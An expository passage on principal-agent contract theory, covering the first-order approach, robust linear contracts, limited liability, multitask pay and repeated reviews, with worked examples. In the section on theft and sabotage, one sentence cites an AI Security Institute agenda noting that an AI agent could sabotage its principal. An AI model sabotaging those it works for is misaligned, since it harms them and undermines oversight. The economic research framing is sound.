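Better measurement is a more practical route to the first best. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) study a principal with rich monitoring data about an agent's action, and judge contracts by how quickly the principal's payoff approaches the first best as the data grow. In the two-action example, suppose the principal gets ten independent measurements of the same effort, each as noisy as the original, and penalizes the agent whenever their average is below zero. A penalty of 2 units is then enough to motivate work. The expected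 burden on a working agent is 0.0016, less than half the burden from a single measurement with a penalty of 3.5 million.

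## When the agent's first-order condition gives the wrong contract

Mirrlees also showed that the method behind Holmstrom's wage formula can give the wrong contract. The method, known as the first-order approach, accounts only for small changes in the agent's effort. Its condition holds wherever the graph of the agent's expected payoff against effort is flat. If the curve has a single peak and no other flat point, the condition finds the agent's best action. A curve with two peaks is flat at each peak and at the bottom of the dip between them, so the method may choose an effort level when the agent would prefer a very different one.

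When the agent's first-order condition gives the wrong contract, the principal always overestimates her payoff. She picks the action she likes best among all those that satisfy the condition, including many that the agent would never choose.

### Mirrlees's counterexample

In Mirrlees's example, the principal picks a number *w*, and the agent then picks the action *a* that maximises

w · e^(−(a + 1)²) + e^(−(a − 1)²)

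The first term is a hill of height *w* centred on −1, and the second is a hill of height 1 centred on 1. Kirkegaard (2012), in *Local Incentive Compatibility in Moral Hazard Problems*, suggests thinking of *w* as a bonus, e^(−(a + 1)²) as roughly the chance of earning it, and the second term as minus the cost of the action. The principal wants *w* near 2 and the action near 1, so she minimises (w − 2)² + (a − 1)².

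The agent prefers an action near 1 if *w* is below 1, and an action near −1 if *w* is above 1. At *w* = 1, he is indifferent between the actions 0.957 and −0.957. The principal's best choice is therefore *w* = 1, if the agent breaks the tie in her favour by choosing 0.957, which gives her a loss of 1.002.

The agent's first-order condition is w = e^(4a) · (1 − a)/(1 + a), and for any w between about 0.34 and 2.90, three different actions satisfy it. A principal who relies on this condition alone chooses w = 1.99 and expects an action of 0.895, which would reduce her loss to 0.011. But 0.895 is the lower of the agent's two local maxima, with a payoff of 1.04. He chooses −0.98 instead because it gives him 2.01, and the principal's loss is then 3.92.

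The principal could not fix this by listing every candidate solution to the simplified problem and crossing out those the agent would reject. *Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs* (Bai, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the correct answer is not on that list. It is missing because, starting from that answer (*w* = 1 and *a* = 0.957), the principal could seemingly do better by raising *w* a little and moving along the lower hill.

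The first-order approach can even select an action that is a local minimum of the agent's payoff. Ke and Ryan (2018), in *A general solution method for moral hazard problems*, give an example in which the principal picks *z* and receives za − 2a², and the agent picks an action *a* between −2 and 2 and receives −za − (a² − 1)². One solution from the first-order approach is z = 1.5 and a = 0.5, with a payoff of 0.25 for the principal. But 0.5 is worse for the agent than any action close to it. At z = 1.5, he would choose about −1.15, and the principal would get −4.38. The best she can do is z = 0, which gives her −2.

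### A failure with ordinary wages

Kirkegaard also constructed a counterexample that looks more like an employment contract. A project is worth 9.4 if it succeeds and 5 if it fails. The agent's utility from a wage *w* is √w, and he can get a utility of 2 elsewhere. He chooses an effort *a* between 0 and 2/3, which lowers his utility by *a* and gives the project a probability of success of p(a) = a + (a² − a³)/2. Effort has increasing returns up to 1/3 and diminishing returns after that.

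| Contract | Wage after failure | Wage after success | Effort the principal expects | Effort the agent chooses | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the first-order approach | 4.03 | 8.31 | 0.464 | 0 | 0.973 |
| Flat wage | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Best contract | 4.00 | 8.35 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.031 |

The contract from the first-order approach differs from the best one by only a few hundredths, but the agent responds to it by doing nothing, because that gives him a utility of 2.007, compared with 2.000 if he supplies the expected effort. The principal then gets less than she would from a flat wage.

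No contract can induce an effort between 0 and 0.5. An agent who chose between those two efforts by tossing a coin would succeed 28.1% of the time at an average cost of 0.25, whereas a steady effort of 0.25 succeeds only 27.3% of the time. So for any bonus, the agent does better with at least one of those two efforts than with 0.25, and the same argument applies to every other effort between them.

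Kirkegaard removes the efforts that no contract can induce and then applies the first-order condition to the rest. He proves that this works whenever effort only shifts the odds between two fixed distributions of outcomes, as when a supplier decides how much of the time to use a new technology instead of an old one. The same technique gives the correct answer to Mirrlees's example.

In both examples, the best contract leaves the agent indifferent between two distant actions. A slightly lower wage for success would make Kirkegaard's agent stop working. This jump is also a problem for a principal who tries to learn the agent's response by assuming that it is smooth.

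### Conditions that guarantee a single peak

In 1985, William Rogerson gave two conditions that together make the first-order approach valid. The first, the monotone likelihood ratio property, makes pay rise with the outcome. The second is that F(x | a), the probability that the outcome is *x* or worse, is convex in effort, meaning that each extra unit of effort reduces this probability by less than the one before.

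This is enough because a rising wage can be treated as a series of small bonuses, each for getting past some threshold *x*. The agent's chance of earning each bonus is 1 − F(x | a), which rises with effort at a diminishing rate, so his expected utility from all the bonuses together does too. If each unit of effort also adds at least as much disutility as the last, his payoff has only one peak.

Many common distributions fail Rogerson's test. If output is normally distributed with a mean equal to effort *a* and a standard deviation of 1, the probability of an output below 1 is 84% when effort is 0, 69% when it is 0.5 and 50% when it is 1. The second half-unit of effort reduces the probability by more than the first.

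Ian Jewitt proposed a weaker condition on outcomes in 1988, which the normal distribution satisfies. Only the running total of F(x | a), added up from the worst outcome to *x*, has to be convex in effort. However, the agent's utility from pay must also be increasing and concave in the outcome. Jewitt ensured this by assuming that the ratio f_a/f is concave in the outcome and by restricting the agent's attitude to risk. The restriction is that ω(z), the agent's utility from the wage at which 1/u′ equals *z*, must be concave in *z*. Kirkegaard (2017), in *A unifying approach to incentive compatibility in moral hazard problems*, notes that logarithmic and exponential utility satisfy this requirement. A positive power of the wage satisfies it only if the exponent is at most 1/2.

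Jewitt's argument fails when pay has a floor, because pay that stays at zero and then rises, as with stock options, is not concave in the outcome. Without a floor, logarithmic utility and normally distributed output meet Jewitt's conditions, but Azevedo and Wolff point out that the wage formula then has no solution.

Rogerson and Jewitt used quite different proofs, which Kirkegaard showed to be versions of one argument:

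1. Suppose that the first-order condition holds at the intended action a\*. The tangent to the agent's payoff curve at a\* is then horizontal, so a\* is his best action if the whole curve lies on or below that line.
2. The height of the line at any other action *a* equals the agent's expected payoff from the same contract under an artificial distribution of outcomes, F(x | a\*) + (a − a\*) · F_a(x | a\*), with costs also extended in a straight line.
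3. Checking whether the agent would deviate to *a* therefore amounts to checking whether he would prefer the real distribution to the artificial one.

Economists already had standard tests for comparing two gambles. One gamble first-order stochastically dominates another if it has a lower chance of falling below any given threshold, and everyone who likes more money prefers it. Second-order dominance compares running totals of these chances, and everyone who likes more money and dislikes risk prefers the dominant gamble. Rogerson's convexity condition means that the artificial distribution dominates in the first-order sense, and Jewitt's means that it dominates in the second-order sense. In the 2012 version, Kirkegaard showed that neither condition can be weakened without using more information about the shape of the contract.

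Kirkegaard's method also helps fill a gap in the theory of informative signals. Holmstrom assumed that the first-order approach remains valid when the principal obtains another signal. John Conlon extended Rogerson's conditions to several signals, but the extended conditions fail when there are enough independent signals of the same kind. Kirkegaard found alternative conditions that still hold as independent signals accumulate. He also found that an extra signal can move the principal's chosen action further from the first best, because it may reduce the cost of inducing some actions much more than others.

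### Adding the most tempting alternative

Mirrlees's remedy was to keep the first-order condition and restore some of the incentive constraints it had replaced. Each restored constraint, known as a no-jump constraint, requires that the agent not prefer one particular alternative action. It is hard to know which alternatives to include because, in principle, the constraints must cover every action at which the agent's payoff is flat, and these actions change with the contract.

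Ke and Ryan showed how to solve the principal's problem with a single constraint when the monotone likelihood ratio property holds. For a given intended action, the principal takes each alternative in turn and finds the most profitable contract that deters the agent from it. The alternative that leaves her with the lowest profit is the one she has to guard against. She then chooses the intended action for which this lowest profit is highest. If the agent earns more than his outside option, she must first work out how much utility he will receive.

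In Kirkegaard's example, the contract must deter the agent from doing nothing. The first-order condition sets the bonus, measured in utility, at 1/p′(a). The agent prefers the intended effort, *a*, to none only if his expected bonus, p(a)/p′(a), is at least *a*. This condition fails for efforts between 0 and 0.5 and holds from 0.5 upwards, so adding it as the single extra constraint leads to the right contract.

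*Monotonicity of optimal contracts without the first-order approach* (Ke and Ryan, 2017) gives a condition under which the best pay still rises with output when the first-order approach fails. Bai and colleagues repair the approach by applying the first-order condition on only one side of the jump. In Mirrlees's example, that means requiring w ≤ 1 and a ≥ 0.5. Every action in this region that satisfies the condition is also the agent's best response. The principal can test a proposed solution this way, but has to know where the jump is.

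### Finding the cheapest contract for each action

Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, find the cheapest contract that induces each action and then compare profits across actions. This avoids the first-order condition because, with finitely many actions, the principal can write down every incentive constraint. They show that finding each contract is a convex programming problem if the agent's utility is utility from pay minus a cost of effort.

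We can write the principal's problem as a choice of the agent's utility after each outcome instead of the wage. The participation and incentive constraints are then linear, and the cost of providing the utility is convex because the agent is risk averse. Any local minimum is therefore a global minimum, so standard software can solve the problem reliably.

The earlier risk-averse agent gets utility √w from pay w and can get 4 elsewhere. He succeeds 40% of the time if he shirks and 80% if he works, but working lowers his utility by 2. In this example, he can also work at half effort, which lowers his utility by 0.8 and succeeds 60% of the time. √w must be at least 4 higher after success than after failure to induce half effort, and at least 6 higher to induce full effort. The last three columns show the principal's expected profit when success is worth 50, 70 or 100 and failure is worth nothing.

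| Action | Wage after failure | Wage after success | Expected pay | Profit at 50 | Profit at 70 | Profit at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirk | 16.00 | 16.00 | 16.00 | 4.00 | 12.00 | 24.00 |
| Half effort | 5.76 | 40.96 | 26.88 | 3.12 | 15.12 | 33.12 |
| Full effort | 1.44 | 51.84 | 41.76 | −1.76 | 14.24 | 38.24 |

The principal lets the agent shirk if success is worth less than 54.4, asks for half effort if it is worth between 54.4 and 74.4, and asks for full effort above that. Full effort costs her 41.76, up from 40 when shirking was the only alternative, because half effort is now the more tempting deviation. She can account for this only if she knows that the agent can choose half effort.

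Ke and Ryan note that Grossman and Hart's method does not apply when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, but a principal can approximate such a problem with a grid. Azevedo and Wolff solved one example with 201 outcomes and 200 actions, and such runs took about a quarter of a second. The calculated wages were erratic in the tails, where outcomes were too rare to affect the total cost much. Azevedo and Wolff's faster algorithm starts from the first-order condition, finds the agent's most profitable deviation, adds a constraint against it, and repeats until no deviation is profitable. It takes 3 to 14 milliseconds, though they can't guarantee that it always finishes.

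### Why a better outside option helps

Rogerson and Jewitt looked for conditions under which the first-order approach is valid no matter how poor the agent's outside option is. Azevedo and Wolff show that any such conditions must exclude even basic cases, but that the approach is valid in many of those cases when the outside option is good enough.

In their main example, the agent has logarithmic utility and initial wealth of $50,000, and pay cannot fall below zero. Output is normally distributed around his effort with a standard deviation of $50,000. The first-order approach fails if his outside option is worth a wage of −$1,000, but it holds at every positive wage they display, up to $50,000. When the outside option is poor, the principal offers a contract that pays nothing unless output is fairly close to the intended level, and the agent may then do better by making no effort. A better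 outside option forces the principal to pay more, so pay starts at a lower output, and the agent's payoff from the intended effort rises faster than his payoff from making no effort.

Their theorem takes the intended effort as given and assumes that the marginal cost of effort keeps rising. It relies on a "safe" region of bad outcomes, in which f_a/f is below some cutoff no higher than zero and the probability of each outcome is convex in effort. With normal output, this includes everything more than one standard deviation below the mean at the lowest possible effort. The theorem covers two cases:

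- **Enough risk aversion:** Jewitt's ω is concave, and −u″/(u′)² grows without limit as the agent gets richer. The safe region must also be able to provide enough incentive. Specifically, the sum of −f_a over the region, multiplied by the most utility that pay could add, must exceed the marginal cost of the intended effort.
- **Logarithmic utility:** The safe region must cover a wide enough range of f_a/f to offset the curvature that the remaining outcomes add to the agent's payoff. With normal output the range is infinite, so this always holds.

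The first case also requires the curvature from the remaining outcomes to be finite. In either case, for every feasible reservation utility above some threshold, the first-order approach is valid and the wage formula, adjusted for the floor, gives the only optimal contract.

The proof tracks the point where pay starts to rise above zero. As the outside option improves, this point moves down into the safe region. Outcomes in that region then help make the agent's payoff concave in effort. The curvature from other outcomes becomes too small to outweigh the rising marginal cost of effort, so the payoff has a single peak.

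The theorem does not specify how good the outside option must be, so Azevedo and Wolff tested 25 numerical cases. They varied the distribution of output, the agent's risk aversion and wealth, the noise and the cost of effort. With Student's *t* noise, where there is no safe region, the approach often failed. In all the other cases, it held at every outside wage above a threshold, which was at most slightly higher than what the agent's contract would be worth to him if the principal could ignore his outside option.

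In Kirkegaard's example, the first-order condition would still give the wrong contract if the agent had a good outside option. Raising the agent's reservation utility from 2 to 3 increases his utility after success and after failure by the same amount, so doing nothing remains just as tempting. The theorem excludes this case because the marginal cost of effort is constant, while the first units of effort have increasing returns.

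## Contracts when fines are limited or the agent's options are unknown

A risk-neutral agent is expensive to motivate only because his pay has a floor, which forces the principal to leave him a rent.

Suppose pay cannot fall below zero. Each unit of money the principal spends on pay after outcome *x* then buys f_a/f units of incentive, where f_a/f is the likelihood ratio from Holmstrom's formula. If the agent is risk-neutral, the principal has no reason to spread pay across outcomes, so she concentrates it on those where f_a/f is highest. If better outcomes are always stronger evidence of effort, f_a/f is highest for the best outcomes.

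### From a jackpot to debt

In 1990, Robert Innes applied this reasoning to a manager who raises money from investors and whose pay must be between zero and the firm's whole output. The best contract gives the manager all the output if it exceeds some cutoff and nothing otherwise.

Such a contract invites manipulation. *When Is (Performance-Sensitive) Debt Optimal?* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2026) explains that the manager would inject his own money to raise output, and the investors would destroy output to keep their payoff from falling. Innes therefore required that the investors' profit never fall as output rises, so one more unit of output can raise the manager's pay by at most one unit. The best contract is then debt, in which the investors receive the first D of output and the manager keeps the rest.

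In the following example, working costs the agent 60. Each contract is the cheapest of its kind that makes him work.

| Output | Chance if working | Chance if shirking | Pay: jackpot | Pay: debt of 125 | Pay: 60% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 20% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 200 | 30% | 20% | 0 | 75 | 120 |
| 300 | 40% | 10% | 200 | 175 | 180 |
| **Average pay** | | | 80 | 92.50 | 120 |
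| **Principal keeps** | | | 120 | 107.50 | 80 |

The jackpot is the cheapest contract, but it leaves the principal with 200 when output is 200 and only 100 when output is 300, so she would prefer the lower output. An agent who had produced 200 would also be willing to buy another 100 of output to collect the prize. Debt removes both temptations. It costs the principal more than the jackpot, but it is still worth offering because it leaves her with more than the 100 she would keep if she paid nothing and let the agent shirk. The 60% share is not worth offering because it leaves her with less than 100.

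Treating pay as the sum of bonuses for reaching 100, 200 and 300 shows why debt is best. A worker is 1.5 times as likely as a shirker to reach 100, 2.3 times as likely to reach 200 and 4 times as likely to reach 300. The principal therefore wants to make the bonus for reaching 300 as large as possible, but no bonus can exceed 100. A bonus of 100 for reaching 300 provides half the incentive she needs, and a bonus of 75 for reaching 200 provides the rest.

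Limited liability also weakens the informativeness principle. Chaigneau and colleagues show that an extra signal can change only the size of the debt, and that the principal should ignore it unless it is informative about effort beyond the fact that output exceeded D. For example, a drug company may be able to repay its debt if and only if a clinical trial succeeds. The state of the economy affects how much the company earns in either case, so it helps investors infer the manager's effort from output, but it should not affect the manager's pay. A failed audit is also useless if it can happen only when output is too low for the manager to earn anything.

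Innes assumed that the first-order approach is valid. Chaigneau and colleagues prove that it is valid here if the marginal cost of effort rises fast enough. They also cite two papers that give the agent more freedom over the distribution of output. Benjamin Hébert found in 2018 that debt remains optimal when the manager can change the spread of output as well as its average. In 2024, Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes relaxed the assumptions about what each distribution costs the agent and found that debt is generally not optimal.

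### The linear program

With finitely many outcomes and a risk-neutral agent, Grossman and Hart's method comes down to one linear program for each action. Let q_ij be the probability of outcome *j* under action *i*, c_i the cost of the action, and t_j the payment. To induce action *i*, she solves

minimise Σⱼ q_ij · t_j

subject to

- Σⱼ q_ij · t_j − c_i ≥ Σⱼ q_kj · t_j − c_k, for every other action *k*
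- t_j ≥ 0, for every outcome *j*

In the example, the program for getting the agent to work minimises 0.1t₀ + 0.2t₁₀₀ + 0.3t₂₀₀ + 0.4t₃₀₀ subject to −0.3t₀ − 0.1t₁₀₀ + 0.1t₂₀₀ + 0.3t₃₀₀ ≥ 60. Its solution is the jackpot contract. Adding the requirement that profit never fall, which is also linear, gives the debt contract.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual puts a price λ_k on each alternative action:

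maximise Σₖ λ_k · (c_i − c_k)

subject to

- Σₖ λ_k · (q_ij − q_kj) ≤ q_ij, for every outcome *j*
- λ_k ≥ 0, for every other action *k*

The price λ_k is the amount by which average pay rises if alternative *k* becomes one unit cheaper for the agent. With only two actions, the dual gives average pay as the extra cost of working divided by 1 − ℓ. Here ℓ is the lowest ratio, across all outcomes, of an outcome's probability if the agent shirks to its probability if the agent works. In the example, average pay is 60/(1 − 0.25) = 80.

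The dual also identifies the actions that no contract can induce. Dütting and colleagues credit this result to Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz, who showed in 1991 that a principal can induce an action unless some mixture of the other actions produces the same distribution of outcomes at a lower average cost to the agent. In Kirkegaard's example, no contract could induce an effort of 0.25 because a mixture of the efforts 0 and 0.5 produces the same distribution at a lower average cost.

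### A guarantee against unknown actions

The linear program requires a complete list of the agent's actions. Suppose that the agent in the example also has a free gamble that yields 300 one time in five and nothing otherwise. Under the debt contract, the gamble pays him 35 on average, while working leaves him with 32.50, so he gambles. The principal's profit falls from 107.50 to 25.

In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) studies a principal who knows some of the agent's actions but nothing about the others, including how likely they are. She judges a contract by the lowest average profit it could give her, whatever else the agent can do. Both parties are risk neutral, pay cannot be negative, the lowest possible output is zero, and no action has a negative cost.

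A linear contract that pays the agent a share α of output guarantees the principal a minimum payoff. Let U be the highest average payoff, after costs, that the agent can get from the known actions.

1. The agent can always take a known action, so whatever he chooses gives him a payoff of at least U.
2. His action costs him at least zero, so his average pay is at least his payoff, and therefore at least U.
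3. For every unit the agent receives, the principal keeps (1 − α)/α units. Her average profit is therefore at least ((1 − α)/α) · U.

If a known action costs *c* and produces R on average, then U is at least αR − *c*, and the guarantee is at least R + *c* − αR − *c*/α. This lower bound is highest when α = √(c/R), where it equals (√R − √c)². The principal picks the known action with the largest such bound.

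If success in the running example is worth 200 instead of 100, working costs 10 and produces 0.8 × 200 = 160 on average, while shirking is free and produces 80 on average. The best share is then √(10/160) = 1/4, and the guarantee is 160 + 10 − 2√1600 = 90.

| Share α | U | Guaranteed profit | Profit if the agent can only work or shirk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 1/8 | 10 | 70 | 140 |
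| 1/4 | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| 1/2 | 70 | 70 | 80 |

The formula does not apply to a share of zero. That row shows 80 because, by convention, an indifferent agent takes the action the principal prefers, here the free one that produces 80.

A principal who was sure she knew every action would offer a share of 1/8, which is equivalent to the bonus of 25 in the original example. Offering 1/4 costs her 20 if she does know every action, but protects her if the agent has others. The worst of these for her would be a free action that succeeds slightly more than 60% of the time. The agent would take it instead of working and earn about 30, and she would still keep about 90. The larger share also protects her if she is wrong about costs. If working really costs 12, an agent with a share of 1/8 shirks and she keeps 70, whereas an agent with 1/4 still works and she keeps 120.

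If success is worth 100, the best share that makes the agent prefer working to shirking would guarantee the principal only about 33. She would do better to pay nothing, which guarantees her 40.

### Why no other contract guarantees more

Carroll proves that no contract, however complicated, has a better guarantee than the best linear one. The shorter of the two proofs, which Lucas Maestri suggested, turns any contract *w* into a linear contract that guarantees at least as much. Let A be the action the agent would choose under *w* if he had only the known actions. Choose the share α so that A earns him the same average pay as under *w*. Now suppose that an agent with the linear contract chooses some action B. Leaving ties aside, there are two cases:

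- **B produces at least as much as A on average.** The principal then earns at least what A would give her, which is the same under both contracts. The original contract cannot guarantee more than that, because the agent might have only the known actions.
- **B produces only a fraction λ of what A does.** Imagine an unknown action that costs the same as B, produces A's results with probability λ, and otherwise produces nothing. Under *w*, this action is at least as good for the agent as B is under the linear contract, so he would take it. The principal would then earn no more than B gives her under the linear contract.

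The debt contract illustrates the second case. It guarantees only about 23, because the agent might have a free gamble that yields 300 slightly more than 18.6% of the time. A linear share of 46.25% costs the same if the agent works, and it guarantees 53.75. (Paying nothing would guarantee 100, since this agent can produce that much for free.)

The worst case is always an action that costs the agent nothing, which may seem unrealistic. Carroll shows that a linear contract is still best if the principal knows a minimum cost for each level of average output, or if she allows for only one unknown action. Offering a menu of contracts does not improve the guarantee, but drawing the contract at random can, because no single set of actions is the worst case for every contract she might draw.

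Paul Dütting, Tim Roughgarden and Inbal Talgam-Cohen showed in 2019 that linear contracts also give the principal the best worst-case guarantee when she knows each action's cost and average output, but not how its results vary.

### Theft and sabotage

The guarantee fails if an unknown action can enrich the agent directly. With a share of 1/4, the agent expects 30 from working. If he could steal materials worth 35 instead of working, he would, and the principal would get no output.

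The principal can allow for theft if she knows the most the agent could gain from it. Suppose that no action benefits the agent by more than *b* apart from his pay. Step 2 of the argument then shows only that his average pay is at least U − *b*, which has the same effect as adding *b* to the cost of every known action. With *b* = 30, the best share doubles to 1/2 and the guarantee falls from 90 to 40. With *b* = 150, the guarantee falls to zero. Carroll therefore calls the model unsuitable for cases where an agent might steal all the output.

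Sabotage is a separate danger because it can leave the principal with a loss. If the agent can cause a loss of up to L, she can pay him α(y + L), where *y* is output. He then earns something even after an ordinary failure, and causing damage would reduce his pay. Suppose the agent in the example can destroy 100. The best share that makes him prefer working to shirking then guarantees her 170 − 2√(10 × 260), or about 68. A tiny share guarantees more, nearly the 80 he can produce for free, because it is enough to deter an agent who gains nothing from sabotage. If he could gain 10 from sabotage, the best guarantee would be only about 36.

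*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that Carroll's result assumes away actions such as corporate sabotage, which nobody should rule out for an AI agent. It lists as an open problem how a principal should trade off the usefulness of such an agent against the probability of harm.

### What linear contracts give up

A principal who knows all the agent's options can usually do better than a linear contract. In the earlier example with outcomes worth 0, 1 and 7, the best linear contract earns her 3 and the best contract of any kind earns 3.5. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen proved that if pay cannot be negative and the agent has *n* actions, the best contract earns at most *n* times as much as the best linear one.

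The proof follows the agent's choices as his share rises from 0 to 1:

1. Number the actions he chooses in order, and let R_i be the average output of action *i* and c_i its cost. He switches to action *i* at the share α_i = (c_i − c_{i−1})/(R_i − R_{i−1}).
2. The switch raises the total surplus, output minus cost, by (1 − α_i)(R_i − R_{i−1}).
3. The principal's profit at that share is (1 − α_i)R_i, which is at least as large. Each switch therefore adds no more to the surplus than the best linear contract earns her. The surplus from his first action, which is free, is no larger either, since she can have all of it by paying nothing.
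4. At a share of 1, the agent maximises the surplus. The largest possible surplus is therefore at most *n* times her profit from the best linear contract, and no contract can earn her more than the surplus.

The gap can come close to this limit, but only in extreme cases. Suppose three actions produce 1, 10 and 100 on average and cost the agent 0, 8.1 and 97.2. The agent needs 90% of output to choose the second and 99% to choose the third, so no linear contract earns the principal more than 1. The third action creates a surplus of 2.8, and the principal could keep nearly all of it with a nonlinear contract if the outcomes distinguished the actions well enough.

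Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen also proved that the worst-case gap grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest average output, and that the same holds for the ratio between the highest and lowest cost. As Dütting and colleagues put it, linear contracts do badly only when the agent has many actions and both outputs and costs vary widely. But even a gap of a factor of two means the principal earns half of what the best contract would bring, which is a heavy loss if the principal could have computed that contract.

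### Tasks that the principal cannot measure

The results so far assume that the principal can base pay on everything she values, but often she can't. For example, test scores show how well a teacher has taught basic skills but not whether the pupils have become more curious. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study how the principal should pay for one task when the agent also has others.

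The agent puts effort t₁ into a measured task and t₂ into an unmeasured one, at total cost C(t₁, t₂). The principal sees t₁ plus noise with variance σ² and pays a fixed sum plus α times what she sees. The agent has exponential utility with risk aversion *r*, as in the earlier formula for a linear share. Holmstrom and Milgrom, who had justified linear pay for this setting in 1987, also assume that people enjoy a certain amount of work, so the agent does some of each task even on a flat wage.

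C₁ is the marginal cost of effort on the first task, and C₁₂ is how fast that marginal cost rises with effort on the second; C₂ and C₂₂ are defined in the same way. The agent chooses his efforts so that C₁ = α and C₂ = 0. If α rises, he raises t₁. When the tasks compete for his time or energy, C₁₂ is positive, so extra effort on the first task pushes C₂ above zero. He brings it back to zero by cutting t₂ by C₁₂/C₂₂ for each unit he adds to t₁.

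If the two kinds of effort are worth B₁ and B₂ per unit to the principal, an extra unit of measured effort is therefore worth only B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂. The best rate of pay is

α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

For example, let C = ½(t₁² + t₂²) + ½t₁t₂ − 1.5(t₁ + t₂). On a flat wage, the agent puts one unit of effort into each task. Each unit of α then adds 4/3 to t₁ and takes 2/3 from t₂. If the principal can measure t₁ perfectly and values it at 1 per unit, the best contracts are:

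| Value of unmeasured effort | Best α | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.33 | 1.33 |

When unmeasured effort is worth 2, flat pay is best even though the principal has a perfect measure of useful work. When unmeasured effort is worth 3, she would like to penalise measured output, but if the agent can lower his measured output at no cost, a penalty is pointless and flat pay is again best.

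The case for flat pay is even stronger when the agent cares only about the total time he spends. Any positive α then makes him give all his time to the measured task, and any negative α makes him abandon it. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, flat pay is best even for a risk-neutral agent. Under flat pay he has no reason to prefer either task, so he divides his time as the principal asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this argument to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time. A bonus for speed would lead the contractor to take less care and give less helpful advice, which a homeowner can't easily measure. Such bonuses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality.

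This argument depends on the agent's willingness to work without incentives. If he dislikes even the first hour, a flat wage gets nothing done.

Another remedy, which Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend, is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A principal can also give the agent ownership of whatever he might neglect. For example, fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales revenue and bear the loss if their restaurant declines. Managers of company-owned restaurants would not bear that loss and typically get no explicit incentive pay.

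A principal who experiments with pay may not discover the problem, because her data cover only the measured task. Suppose that for a second agent, each task makes the other easier, with C = ½(t₁² + t₂²) − ½t₁t₂ − ½(t₁ + t₂). Like the first agent, he puts one unit of effort into each task on a flat wage, and each unit of α adds 4/3 to his measured effort. But it also raises his unmeasured effort by 2/3, whereas it lowers the first agent's by 2/3. If unmeasured effort is worth 2 per unit, the best α is 0 for the first agent and 2 for the second, but the principal cannot learn which of them she has hired from any amount of data on measured output.

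## What repetition adds when the agent's costs are known

A principal who hires the same agent for many rounds sees many outcomes. If she already knows his costs and the outcome probabilities, she doesn't need those outcomes to choose a contract, but they still help her tell whether he has been working. Better evidence of his effort reduces the extra pay he requires for bearing risk.

The earlier agent has utility √w, loses 2 units of utility by working, and can get 4 units elsewhere. He succeeds 80% of the time if he works and 40% if he shirks. The best one-round contract pays him 49 if he succeeds and 4 if he fails, which averages 40 when he works. If the principal could observe the work, she could pay him a flat 36.

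### Reviewing the agent's record

Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, studies a principal who pays a flat wage and checks the agent's record at intervals. Neither party can make a binding promise beyond the current round. The scheme, called a review strategy, works as follows:

1. For R rounds, the principal pays the flat wage whatever the outcomes.
2. She then counts the successes. The agent passes if there are at least 0.8R − B, where 0.8R is a working agent's average and B is a margin for bad luck.
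3. If he passes, a new review begins. If he fails, the parties use the one-round contract for M rounds and then start again.

The flat wage must lie between 36 and 40 for both parties to prefer it to the one-round contract. At a wage of 38, an agent who works has a utility of 4.16 per round, compared with 4 in a penalty phase. Shirking raises his utility by 2 per round, so the penalty phase must last at least 12 times as long as the review to deter him from shirking for the whole review.

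By the law of large numbers, a working agent's success rate settles close to 80% as the review gets longer. The typical error in his total grows only with the square root of R. Radner therefore lets B grow faster than √R but more slowly than R. If B is proportional to R to the power of 3/4, for example:

| Rounds per review | Margin B | Success rate needed | Chance that a worker fails is at most | Rounds he could shirk and still average the quota |
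|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 70% | 16% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 316 | 76.8% | 1.6% | 7.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 79% | 0.16% | 2.5% |

The upper limits come from Chebyshev's inequality and are very cautious. With 100 rounds, a worker's actual chance of failing is about 0.6%.

The agent can work in every round, which gives him a payoff of nearly 4.16 because he rarely fails the review. He can do better only by saving effort. If he still passes, he falls at most B successes short of a worker's average, and B is tiny compared with the number of rounds in a long review. If he fails, the penalty outweighs the effort he saved. His best response therefore produces almost as much as steady work, and the principal pays a flat wage for it.

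This holds only if the parties are patient. With reviews of 100 rounds, even an endless penalty would not deter an agent who valued the next round at less than 99.92% of the current one. Longer reviews give better evidence but delay the penalty further, so they require more patience. Radner first chooses a review long enough to come within a given distance of the first best, then shows that it works if both parties are patient enough.

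The agent will not work steadily even then. If he works from the start of a 100-round review, he reaches 70 successes after about 88 rounds and can shirk for the rest. If he falls too far behind to pass, he gives up. Radner suggests giving him a share of any successes above the quota and making the penalty longer the further he falls short. The principal is also tempted to stop paying the flat wage once he has met the quota. The agent deters her by threatening to respond with a long period of doing only what is best for him in each single round.

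*Optimal Principal Agent Contracts for a Class of Incentive Schemes* (1990), a Bell Labs paper, also starts from a constant wage. Under its running test, the agent keeps the job as long as his cumulative losses, relative to a required rate of profit, stay below a limit.

A principal can also tighten the standard as the record grows. Rubinstein and Yaari (1983), in *Repeated Insurance Contracts and Moral Hazard*, use this idea to explain no-claims discounts. A fully insured customer has no reason to take care in any single year. The insurer therefore charges a low premium only if the customer's average claim so far is no higher than a careful customer's expected claim plus a margin. Otherwise, she charges so much that he would be better off uninsured. After *t* insured years, the margin is

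√(2λσ² · log log t / t)

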